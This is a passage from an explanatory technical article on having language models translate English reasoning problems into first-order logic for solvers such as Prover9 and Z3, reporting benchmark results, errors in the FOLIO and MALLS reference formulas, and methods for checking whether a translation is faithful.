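Any object that is not a popular Netflix show makes this formula true, because the "if" part is then false. Karen could be that object. The premise therefore allows *Black Mirror* to be popular without being on Karen's list. Neither the statement nor its negation follows, so the system answers "uncertain". Prover9 reports no error, since the formula is well formed and the reasoning from it is correct.

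A translation that is too strong is more dangerous than one that is too weak, because it can produce a valid proof of something the text does not support, while a weak one usually loses an answer. If the text had said only that Karen binge-watches some popular Netflix shows, nothing would follow about *Black Mirror*. But a model that translated "some" as "for all" would give Prover9 the original formula, and Prover9 would prove that *Black Mirror* is not popular.

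### What the solver added in 2023

The table gives Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-4 as percentages. When the formulas did not run, Logic-LM used the model's chain-of-thought answer instead.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Formulas that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA: five-step chains about fictional characters | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 |
| ProofWriter: computer-generated rules, up to five steps | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
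| FOLIO: problems that experts wrote in natural English | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction: putting objects in order | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
| LSAT logic games | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

On the LSAT games, about two thirds of the answers came from chain of thought because the formulas did not run. The formulas ran for the remaining third, and 60.0% of those answers were correct. On PrOntoQA every translation ran, but one answer in six was wrong. GPT-4 could already follow that dataset's chains of reasoning without help, so the translation step mostly introduced errors.

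Olausson and colleagues found a similar split. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 with Prover9 answered 98.3% of the problems correctly, 26 points more than with chain of thought. StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 10 points higher with Prover9 than GPT-4 did with chain of thought. On FOLIO, the prover raised StarCoder+ from 41.8% to 56.0% and GPT-3.5 from 54.9% to 62.6%, but GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ProofWriter suits a solver because its sentences are short and regular. Its problems also have 18.8 premises on average, compared with 5.3 in FOLIO, and irrelevant premises don't cause a solver to make mistakes.

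The researchers also had the models write the formulas and then work out the answer themselves. The models did no better this way than when they answered directly, so most of the gain came from Prover9 and not from writing the formulas.

SatLM's results show the value of leaving the planning to a solver. Using OpenAI's code-davinci-002, it solved 69.4% of arithmetic problems that call for systems of equations, compared with 46.5% for chain of thought and 43.4% for a model that wrote programs. On a broader set of school arithmetic problems, where the text usually suggests the order of the steps, SatLM scored 71.8% and the program-writing model 72.7%. Z3 can also expose translation errors. If the equations contradict each other or allow several answers, SatLM can abstain, whereas a program that runs to the end gives no sign of a problem.

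### Where LINC's translations failed

Olausson and colleagues sorted the errors on FOLIO into three types. The first is missing information that any reader would supply. One problem stated that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation required the reader to be a person and the thing read to be a book, but it included no formula stating that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book, so the prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge.

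Another type of error comes from the choice of predicates. The model used the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician to translate the description of Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician. The prover treats this predicate as one indivisible symbol, so it could not derive that Schmidt was German.

The remaining type is malformed formulas, which made up 38% of the output for StarCoder+, 24% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for GPT-4. Most often, the model used a symbol inconsistently. For example, it might write Summer(July4), which makes Summer a predicate, and then Loves(Alex, Summer), which makes it a name.

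Missing information weakens the premises, so LINC answered "uncertain" for 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it solved only 60% of the problems whose correct answer was "true" or "false", compared with 75% for chain of thought.

With chain of thought, GPT-4 made different errors, sometimes reversing a rule. Given that students with a certain visa need a work permit and that Mike needs one, it concluded that Mike had that visa. At least one method was wrong on 74 of the 182 problems, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty. A system that chose the better method for each problem could therefore have done much better than either method alone.

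### Repairing malformed formulas

The simplest way to repair a faulty translation is to feed the solver's error message back to the model. Logic-LM shows the model its faulty formula, the error message (for example, that a variable has no quantifier) and some examples of corrections. On FOLIO, this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran barely changed, from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message helps the model write a formula the solver can read, but doesn't show whether the formula matches the sentence.

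The method also requires a model that can understand the messages, which small models often cannot. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, instead trained four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on translations. On FOLIO, the share of Qwen3-4B's translations that ran rose from 6.4% to 60.1%, and the share of all problems it answered correctly rose from 3.5% to 40.4%.

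They then split the task in two. The model writes only the list of predicates, a second model can correct the number of arguments each one takes, and the first model then writes the formulas. On PrOntoQA, which was not in the training data, the split alone raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 51.6% to 64.4%. On FOLIO, it lowered accuracy slightly.

A program can also prevent some errors while the model is writing. In grammar-constrained decoding, which Raspanti and colleagues applied to logic in 2025, the program has a grammar of allowed formulas and, before the model produces each token, rules out every token that would break the grammar. This can stop a model from leaving out a connective or adding a stray bracket. But the usual kind of grammar describes only the shape of a formula, not whether Summer was a predicate three lines earlier, so a formula can obey the grammar and still fail in the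 solver.

Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, address this with a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a formula fit together. Their system builds the tree from the outside in:

1. The model decides whether the sentence is a plain statement, a quantified statement or a combination joined by words such as "and" or "not".
2. It identifies the outermost quantifier or connective and rewrites what remains as one or more simpler sentences.
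3. It repeats this for each simpler sentence until only plain statements are left.
4. An ordinary program goes through the finished tree and declares every name and predicate. It then goes through the tree again and writes the solver's code.

The model never writes the solver's code, so it cannot make mistakes in that notation.

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Putra and colleagues compared their system, NL2Logic, with grammar-constrained decoding on 13 open models. The results for the largest, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, show that valid syntax is a poor guide to correct answers. On FOLIO, NL2Logic produced valid syntax for 99% of the sentences, compared with 81% for grammar-constrained decoding, but it answered only 40% of the problems correctly, while grammar-constrained decoding answered 61%. No model did better than 40% on FOLIO with NL2Logic, although each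 problem has only three possible answers. Smaller models usually did better with NL2Logic than with grammar-constrained decoding, because without the tree they produced few formulas that ran.

Splitting sentences into parts can damage their meaning. The system translated "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", then tried to simplify that sentence in the same way, and never finished. It also translates each sentence separately. If a premise is that John is Alice's father and the question is whether he is her parent, the system creates two unrelated predicates, so the answer doesn't follow.

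One of the paper's own illustrations contains a formula that appears to be wrong. The sentence is that Rina is either a student who does not know that caffeine is a drug, or a non-student who does. The printed formula is:

(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina))

If Aware means "knows that caffeine is a drug", this formula is true in exactly the situations where the sentence is false. It is correct only if Aware means "unaware". Both readings have the same syntax, and a solver would accept either.

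A syntax check cannot establish that a translation is right, because it examines only the formula and not the original sentence, which the solver never receives. Researchers have since tried to measure directly how a formula relates to its sentence. The consistency check that Bos recommended catches a few errors, but most wrong formulas, including the one with the wrong quantifier above, are consistent with everything around them.

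### Choosing the target logic

A translation can also fail because the target language has no way to express the sentence. Pyke, the engine that Logic-LM uses for ProofWriter, does not directly support negation, although many of the sentences need it. In 2025, Pei, Du and Jin reported in *FoVer* that GPT-4o often wrote negation signs anyway, one of the main reasons only 50.5% of its translations ran. When it wrote Python code for Z3 instead, 97.0% ran, and correct answers rose from 37.0% to 95.5% of all problems. They had also improved the prompt, so the change of solver accounts for only part of the gain.

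Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, isolated the effect of the logic by leaving out the language model. They used a fixed program to translate object-ordering puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a public set of reasoning tests, into two logical languages, then solved the puzzles in each. The first language could state only that one object comes before another. The second, which they call typed, could also fix an object's position and state that every object of one type comes before every object of another.

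Suppose three books stand on a shelf, the green one is to the left of the blue one, and the red one is leftmost. The precedence language can express only the first fact, before(green, blue), which leaves three possible orders. The typed language adds position(red, 1), which leaves one. The typed solver scored 1.000 on both the main set of 120 puzzles and a held-out set of 60. The precedence-only solver scored 0.208 on the main set and 0.167 on the held-out set.

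The score is perfect partly because the test included only puzzles that the typed language could express. The low score is more informative, because it means that a perfect translator limited to precedence would have failed on about four fifths of the puzzles.

However, a richer language gives a model more ways to make mistakes. On a separate set of generated puzzles with types, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning answered 18.3% correctly by itself and 4.2% when it had to translate them for the typed solver. The best language to translate into is the simplest one that can express the problem, but a designer may not know in advance which one that is.

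### Translated rules in an output layer

The output layers and training penalties described earlier need a propositional rule, which until recently an expert had to write. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write such a rule from a description. Their benchmark, auto-nesy-bench, has 18 tasks, including driving, Sudoku, sushi rankings and Warcraft routes. The model's rule goes into a semantic probabilistic layer, which enforces it as a hard rule.

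They score a rule by comparing the combinations of true and false it allows with those the expert's rule allows. The self-driving car's rule, (G ∧ C) → F, allows seven of the eight combinations of "green", "clear" and "forward". Suppose a model writes (G ∧ C) ↔ F, which also forbids moving forward in any other case. This rule is too strict. It allows four of the seven combinations and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 4/7 and its F1 is 0.73. A rule that forbids nothing is too loose, with a recall of 1, a precision of 7/8 and an F1 of 0.93.

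The best open model tested on auto-nesy-bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.786. It reached 0.963 on logic puzzles that a program had generated from formulas, but only 0.324 on a set of harder constraint problems, such as those in textbooks on scheduling and combinatorics. Writing a detailed description of a problem already involves much of an expert's work, and across all the models, replacing these descriptions with plainer ones lowered the average F1 on the benchmark from 0.455 to 0.330.

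The notation also affected the scores, even though every version expressed propositional logic. The average F1 was 0.575 when the models wrote code for CPMpy, a Python library for constraints, and 0.364 when they wrote the lists of numbers that SAT solvers read. The models had probably seen far more Python in training.

Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with rules that three of the models had written using the best prompt and notation. gpt-oss-120b wrote a rule equivalent to the expert's on 16 of the 18 tasks, and networks trained with its rules usually performed about as well as those trained with the expert's. Of the two smaller models, one failed to produce a usable rule on six tasks and the other on seven.

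A rule that is too strict harms accuracy more than one that is too loose. If the layer forbids a correct output, the network can never produce it, however clear the image is. When that output is the label of a training example, its probability is 0, so the loss, −log 0, is infinite, and no change to the weights can reduce it. If the layer allows an incorrect output, the network can still learn from examples to give it a low probability. For Warcraft, gpt-oss-120b's rule allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as it should have, and the network's F1 fell by only 0.03. On a task about coloured shapes, the smallest model's rule allowed only 2% of the correct combinations, and F1 fell by 0.11.

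These two results are weak evidence on their own, because F1 sometimes fell by as much as 0.09 even when the model's rule was exactly right. The argument from the layer's design is stronger. But if the rule is loose, the layer no longer guarantees the rule that the designer wanted, and testing accuracy on familiar images does not reveal this. On unfamiliar images, the network may produce the outputs that the missing part of the rule should have blocked.

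The benchmark also makes the translation easier by listing every variable in the prompt with its name and meaning, so the model only has to connect them. It cannot invent a symbol like NaziGermanPolitician, or use different symbols for "father" and "parent". Bortolotti and colleagues supplied the variables to measure the writing of rules separately from the choice of symbols, and because two formulas with different symbols are hard to compare. Someone who starts with only a text would have to choose the variables first, and could make additional mistakes there that the benchmark does not measure.

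### Models with and without a solver

By 2025, the models compared with solvers had become much better at reasoning by themselves. The table shows Pei and colleagues' results on FOLIO, as percentages. Coverage is the share of problems whose formulas ran, selective accuracy is the share of those problems answered correctly, and yield is the share of all problems answered correctly. Their own system, FoVer, writes code for Z3 and can add background knowledge that the text leaves out. Unlike Pan and colleagues, Pei and colleagues counted every failed run as a wrong answer.

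| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | 100 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | Logic-LM | 74.9 | 82.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | FoVer | 96.1 | 73.8 | 70.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chain of thought | 100 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Logic-LM | 64.0 | 85.4 | 54.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | FoVer | 93.6 | 81.1 | 75.9 |

Logic-LM has a lower yield than chain of thought but a higher selective accuracy. Neither comparison is entirely fair. The comparison of yield penalises Logic-LM for problems it failed to translate, although it could have used the model's own answers to them. If chain of thought had scored its average of 72.4% on the quarter of the problems where GPT-4o's formulas failed, the combination would have reached about 80%. The comparison of selective accuracy uses only the problems that Logic-LM could translate but includes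 all of them for chain of thought, and problems that are hard to translate may also be hard to reason about. FoVer translated nearly all the problems and had about the same yield as chain of thought, so on these problems the solver provided a record that a person can check but hardly improved accuracy.

On ProofWriter, by contrast, GPT-4o's yield was 43.5% with chain of thought and 95.5% with FoVer. ProofWriter problems contain long lists of artificial rules that state everything needed to reach the answer.

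Pei and colleagues also used FoVer to check whether a language model's written reasoning supported its answer. For reasoning about specific facts, such as who founded a company, FoVer's verdicts with GPT-4o were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the model's direct judgments. For looser questions that call for interpretation, FoVer was right 59.2% of the time and direct judgment 79.2%. Some of these looser questions had several possible readings, but a formula can have only one.

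Small models that run on a laptop show the largest gains from a solver. On the main set of ordering puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, Ramírez and Alvarez's Qwen3-4B answered 31.7% correctly alone and 93.3% with the typed solver. On puzzles with seven objects, the figures were 2.5% and 92.5%. The test's token limits inflate this gain. The model had at least 1,024 tokens for its formulas but only 128 to answer or reason in ordinary language, which is very little for a seven-object puzzle.

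The solver's advantage also relied on a repair program. Qwen3-4B's own formulas expressed only 47.5% of the necessary constraints correctly, and the solver got 27.5% of the puzzles right with them, fewer than the model did by itself. The repair program compared each constraint with the phrase it came from and fixed reversed arguments and notation, which raised the share of correct constraints to 98.2%. A fixed program could translate all these puzzles without any language model, so much of the solver's advantage was due to the regular wording of the text.

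The same system helped other models less. Google's Gemma 3n went from 35.0% to 37.5% on those puzzles. On the generated puzzles with types, Qwen3-4B did slightly better by itself (85.0%) than with the solver (81.7%), and used much less computation.

In these tests, a solver improves accuracy most when the text states its constraints explicitly and the answer requires a long chain of inferences or a search through many combinations. It adds little when the inference is short and the wording is the hard part. The strongest models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4o at both reasoning and translation. A model that can write a million-line proof in Lean probably doesn't need Prover9 for a five-step argument, so the solver's main benefit on short problems is likely to be a trace that can be checked.

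That trace is useful only if someone compares the formulas with the text. Ramírez and Alvarez made this easier by having the model attach to each constraint the phrase it came from. Qwen3-4B's answer was right in 99.1% of cases when its list of constraints was complete and every constraint was correct and had a supporting phrase. When any of these conditions failed, the answer was never right. But Ramírez and Alvarez checked for missing constraints against a complete list that their program had already made. A user with a new problem has no such list and must read the text to see what the model left out.

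## Checking whether a translation is faithful, from 2024

Someone who uses a solver on a new text usually has no correct formulas to check the translation against. From 2024, researchers built programs that look for translation errors without such formulas. Others rechecked the standard benchmarks and found that many of the formulas supplied as correct answers were wrong.

### What a formula is judged against

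"The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" has an obvious translation:

Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B)

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, point out that nothing in this formula fixes the meaning of Cube. If someone renames the symbols, as when P17 replaced Dog, nobody can tell whether the formula fits the sentence. They therefore judge a formula relative to three things:

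- The signature is the list of permitted symbols, here A, B, Cube, Tet and LeftOf.
- The labelling gives each symbol a meaning in ordinary language, such as "x is a cube" for Cube(x).
- The background axioms are formulas that hold throughout the subject, such as ∀x (Cube(x) → ¬Tet(x)), which rules out an object that is both a cube and a tetrahedron.

A translation is correct if, given the meanings of the formula's symbols and the axioms, the formula is true exactly when the sentence is. Whether two translations count as equivalent can depend on the axioms.

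The survey's main example is "Every student passed some exam", which has at least three defensible translations:

1. ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
2. ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
3. ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

If the text goes on to state that the only exam was in logic, a solver can conclude from formula 1 that every student passed logic. Formula 2 does not allow this, because it represents only a property of students, not exams. If the text adds that a C is not a sufficient grade and that Anna got a C in logic, only formula 3 has the symbols to express this. Formula 2 is the simplest, so it is still a good choice for a text that never mentions exams again.

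A solver would report that no two of these formulas are equivalent, because they use different symbols. An axiom relating the symbols can resolve this. Formulas 1 and 2, for example, are equivalent under the axiom ∀x (PassedSomeExam(x) ↔ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))).

The sentence also has an ambiguity of scope, like "Every dog chased a cat", and no such axiom removes it. All three formulas let different students pass different exams, but a speaker could mean that everybody passed the same one:

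∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

This uses the same symbols as formula 1 but reverses the order of the quantifiers. The symbols of formula 2 cannot express the difference.

### Two tasks in one score

Translating a sentence therefore requires choosing a signature and its meanings, then writing the formula with those symbols. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, used the distinction between these two tasks to explain why two well-known studies from 2024 reported such different results for GPT-4. In the study that introduced FOLIO, GPT-4's accuracy was about 52%, or 62% with worked examples in the prompt. It scored around 80% in the study that introduced MALLS, a collection of 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 itself had generated.

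Neither study supplied a signature, so neither could directly test whether the model's formula was equivalent to the reference, the formula the benchmark gives as correct. FOLIO's test ran a prover on the translated premises and conclusion and checked whether its verdict was right. One mistranslated sentence can make the verdict on a whole story wrong. If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent, it gets all six sentences of a story right only 53% of the time. The test can also pass a bad translation, since a prover may reach the right verdict from wrong formulas.

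MALLS used a measure called the LE score, which ignores the quantifiers and treats each predicate as a propositional letter. It pairs the predicates of the two formulas, tries every truth assignment, and reports the share on which the formulas agree. Take "Every country located in EU is an EU country", with this reference and this translation:

- Reference: ∀x ((Country(x) ∧ InEU(x)) → EUCountry(x))
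- Translation: ∀x (CountryInEU(x) → EUCountry(x))

The translation is reasonable, but it differs from the reference on one of the eight assignments, so it scores 0.875. If a model copied the reference but changed "for all" to "there is", it would score a perfect 1, although the meaning would be quite different.

MALLS also reported BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts short runs of symbols the two texts share. The reasonable translation above scores 0.18.

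The average LE score can be higher than the share of translations that are right. When Brunello and colleagues evaluated GPT-4o-mini's translations of FOLIO sentences, the average LE score was 0.91, but only 73% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. Across four models and two datasets, the correlation between the LE score and the solver's result on equivalence ranged from 0.44 to 0.64.

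Their own test gives the model the signature with its labelling, then uses Z3 to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to the reference. OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 80% of 1,565 FOLIO sentences and 94% of 159 exercises from a logic course. The other three models, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Qwen3, passed on 72% to 74% of the FOLIO sentences and 84% to 85% of the exercises.

A model might have seen FOLIO's formulas in training, so they added tests with newly generated formulas. In one, the model had to find the correct formula among up to eight copies that each contained a single change, such as "or" for "and". GPT-4o-mini found it for 89% of the FOLIO sentences. In a harder test, the model had to rank formulas by how close they were to the sentence, with the correct formula and an equivalent one at the top and two forms of its negation at the bottom. GPT-4o-mini ranked them correctly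 for 44% of the sentences, and o3-mini for 82%. So GPT-4o-mini could often recognise the right formula but did not reliably recognise the same meaning in another form.

The survey found no work that directly evaluates how well models choose a signature. It recommends supplying a labelled signature and counting only logical equivalence. This makes results comparable but, as on auto-nesy-bench, does not test the choice of symbols.

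### Wrong answers in the answer key

Equivalence with a reference is a good test only if the reference is right. Among the FOLIO sentences on which both GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini were marked wrong every time, Brunello and colleagues found 93 where the mistake was in the reference. One was "Some musicians love music", with the reference ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)). This has the same flaw as the mistranslated Netflix premise, since it is true if anyone is not a musician. o3-mini correctly used ∧ instead of → but was marked wrong.

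Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked reference formulas by hand. Two reviewers with a background in logic went through all 275 items of FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 items of the MALLS test set, which its makers had described as checked by people. Each reviewer took half and then checked the other's half. Before discussing their judgments, they disagreed on whether the formula was correct for 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items.

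| | FOLIO | MALLS | Logic course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong reference formula | 42.5% | 42% | 0% |
| of which malformed | 10.5% | 3% | 0% |
| Ambiguous sentence | 17.8% | 51% | 8.4% |

The third column is a control made up of exercises that a textbook's grading software had already validated. The percentages in the third row are shares of all items.

FOLIO's figure counts a story of about six sentences as one item, and one bad formula makes the whole item wrong. The 275 items contain 73 stories and 202 single conclusions, or about 640 sentences. If each of the 117 wrong items has just one bad sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong, and the true figure is higher if some stories have several. Every MALLS item is a single sentence, so the 42% there is the share of wrong sentences, though it covers only the first 100 of 1,000 test items.

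A typical error in MALLS reverses a rule. For "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", the reference formula means that if a vacation is relaxing, it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. Other errors may come from the instructions for MALLS's human checkers, which allowed either a universal or an existential quantifier when a sentence did not contain a word such as "every" or "some". For example, the instructions accept a formula for "A turtle has a shell and can swim" that means only that some turtle has a shell and can swim.

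The reviewers called a sentence ambiguous when, with the symbols fixed, it had several defensible translations that were not equivalent. "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not rule out a pet that is both. "An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission ..." may give one way to qualify as non-profit or define the term. "Some pets are not mammals" may require one such pet or at least two. A benchmark with only one reference translation per sentence counts the other reading as an error. Whether a sentence is ambiguous is partly a matter of judgment, and the reviewers initially disagreed about it for 10.2% of the FOLIO items and 13% of the MALLS items.

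They then tested three models against the original references and the corrected ones. Each model received the signature. The table gives the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | FOLIO, corrected and unambiguous | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected | MALLS, corrected and unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 50.9 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 93.9 |
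| Qwen3 (30B) | 47.5 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 52.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

Gemma 4, an open model from Google, was 2.5 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini on the original FOLIO references and 12.7 points ahead on the corrected ones. Bad references lower a strong model's score more, because more of its correct formulas get marked as wrong. Some of the gain may come from the signatures, which the reviewers also corrected where symbols had been used inconsistently. The reviewers did not see the models' formulas while they worked, so they can't have favoured one model's way of writing them.

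The comparisons of chain of thought with Prover9 and Z3 scored answers against FOLIO's labels ("true", "false" or "uncertain"), not its formulas, so wrong formulas did not directly affect the scores. But 17 of the 202 labels in the validation set (8.4%) were also wrong, which is more than the gap between GPT-4's scores with the prover and with chain of thought.

Researchers still use both benchmarks. For example, *LSEG* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it translates, and reports better logical equivalence on FOLIO and MALLS. When a reference translation is wrong, a model can score on that item only by making the same mistake.

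### Translating back

Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference at all. One substitute is to translate the formula back into English and see whether the meaning survives. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Their system works as follows:

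1. A model translates the rule into a formula, using a fixed list of symbols for the subject.
2. In a new call, a model that sees only the formula translates it back into English.
3. In another new call, a model translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, by searching for an interpretation in which one is true and the other false.

If they differ, a model checks the steps in order, identifies the earliest one that changed the meaning, and explains the error. The system then repairs that step and redoes the later ones, up to three times. This worked best when Claude made the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 often identified the wrong step, and its results recovered when Claude took over only the diagnosis.

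The check's design lets some wrong formulas pass. Suppose a model translates "every dog is an animal" as ∀x (Animal(x) → Dog(x)). An accurate translation back gives "every animal is a dog", and an accurate second translation into logic gives the same wrong formula. The two formulas match, so the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formulas can agree when neither fits the text. The comparison in step 4 doesn't use the original sentence, so it mainly tests the second and third translations, but the formula someone wants to use comes from the first.

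They do offer evidence that the check is informative. They used a separate network, trained on textual entailment, to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. But a bad translation back into English would cause both a failed check and a change in meaning, even if the first formula was correct, so this correlation is weaker evidence about the first formula than it seems.

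### Comparing several candidates

A model can also translate the same sentence many times, as in LINC, and a solver can compare the results. *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents CLOVER, which has the model break a sentence into parts and translate longer and longer pieces, starting with the simplest. This can be done in several ways, so it produces several formulas. The solver Z3 groups the equivalent ones, and CLOVER picks the largest group, on the theory that correct translations agree with one another while mistakes differ.

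That theory fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Ryu and colleagues observed that this sometimes happens, so they added a second method, which their paper illustrates with scheduling puzzles. One puzzle includes the sentence "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days ..." GPT-4o tended to translate the first half correctly but not the second. Suppose one candidate translation covers only the first half and another covers both. Z3 searches for a situation that separates them, such as tours of Sales on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, which satisfies the first candidate but not the second. The model then only has to check whether the sentence fits that schedule. The sentence doesn't fit, so CLOVER drops the first candidate.

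This turns a hard question about formulas into an easier one about a particular case. CLOVER did better than earlier solver-based systems on seven benchmarks, with the largest gain in translation accuracy on the most complex formulas. But the second method needs at least two candidates that differ in meaning. If every candidate leaves out "and on no other days", no situation separates them and the error goes undetected.

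### Asking a model to judge

The simplest check is to ask a model whether the sentence and the formula match. In the audit, Brunello and colleagues tested this as a way to save reviewers' time. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure", and proposes a new formula unless the answer is "yes". A person then reviews the unsure cases first, the rejected ones next, and the accepted ones last.

One experiment simulated a reviewer who corrects every error on sight. With Gemma 4 as the judge, 90% of the FOLIO formulas were correct after the reviewer had checked about 20% of them. Reaching 90% by reviewing the original dataset in random order would require checking 76%. For MALLS, checking about 5% was enough. Gemma 4 rejected about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. It accepted roughly half of each dataset, and more than 97% of the formulas it accepted were correct.

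The judges were worse at repairing formulas than at spotting bad ones. Averaged over three models and three datasets, only about half of the formulas that a judge rejected and rewrote were correct after the rewrite. So Brunello and colleagues recommend testing the judge on a small sample whenever the model or dataset is new, then using it as a first filter for human review.

Weaker judges can be useless as filters. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) introduces LongFaithCheck, a benchmark of 1,000 correct pairs of sentence and formula and 1,000 pairs in which the formula contains one deliberate error. The sentences are long, with seven to ten predicates each. Of the three small open models used as judges, the best, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model accepted 95% of the wrong ones.

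### FOL-Proof, step by step

Each of these checks ultimately relies on a language model's reading of the sentence. FOL-Proof gets its reading from a grammar. It uses the English Resource Grammar, the one that leaves questions of scope open, to work out which formulas a sentence can have, and then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them:

1. It checks that the model's formula is well formed, with a quantifier for every variable and the same number of arguments for a predicate each time it appears.
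2. It parses the sentence. "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope" has one analysis in which the students used the telescope and another in which the teacher had it.
3. For each analysis, it lists the possible scope readings, meaning the permitted orders of the quantifiers.
4. It converts each reading into a formula by fixed rules. If the rules do not cover a construction, it marks that reading as unsupported.
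5. It matches the names of the predicates, allowing for spelling and word forms such as Saw and see, but not for synonyms.
6. It asks Z3 whether any interpretation makes the model's formula true and a reading false, or the other way round.

If no such interpretation exists for at least one reading, FOL-Proof certifies the formula. It rejects the formula if it has searched every analysis and reading and the formula differs from all the supported ones. Otherwise it abstains, for example when a sentence has too many analyses to search or Z3 runs out of time.

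For "Every student saw a teacher", step 4 gives two formulas:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y)))
- ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Saw(x, y)))

A model that writes either one gets a certificate, as does a model that writes ∀x ∃y (Student(x) → (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y))), which is equivalent to the first. If the model writes Saw(y, x), so that the teachers see the students, Z3 finds a counterexample to each reading, such as a student who saw nobody but whom a teacher saw, and FOL-Proof rejects the formula.

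A certificate records the analysis, the reading and every rule that went into the formula, so another program or a person can recheck it. A rejection is less final, because FOL-Proof skips unsupported analyses and may reject a correct formula whose reading it skipped.

### How well it detects errors

Clark and Katz copied correct formulas and put one error in each copy, such as a reversed implication, a missing condition, an extra "not" or a swapped quantifier. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas each check accepted, then the percentage of altered formulas it rejected. All the checks except FOL-Proof use Qwen2.5.

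| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Model as judge | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
| Translate back and again, compare formulas | 90.3 / 22.0 | 93.1 / 17.3 | 4.9 / 96.0 |
| Translate back, compare the English clause by clause | 53.0 / 86.3 | 97.7 / 97.6 | 59.1 / 68.4 |

The third row shows the weakness of the round trip. On the short sentences of ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, Qwen2.5 usually translated an altered formula into English and back unchanged, so the round trip missed the error. Comparing the English with the original sentence caught far more errors. On long sentences, the model garbled nearly every formula in translation, so the round trip rejected correct ones too.

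FOL-Proof's perfect score on ProofWriter is partly due to the test's design, which started from correct formulas that FOL-Proof had already certified. Of all 8,049 correct ProofWriter formulas, FOL-Proof accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest. It accepted every correct formula on the other benchmarks.

The next test used 3,000 real translations by three small models on LongFaithCheck. FOL-Proof agreed with the reference on 99.7% of them. Since 23.1% of the translations were correct, a program that rejected everything would have scored 76.9%. In all ten disagreements, FOL-Proof certified a formula that the reference did not support, and these cases fall into two patterns.

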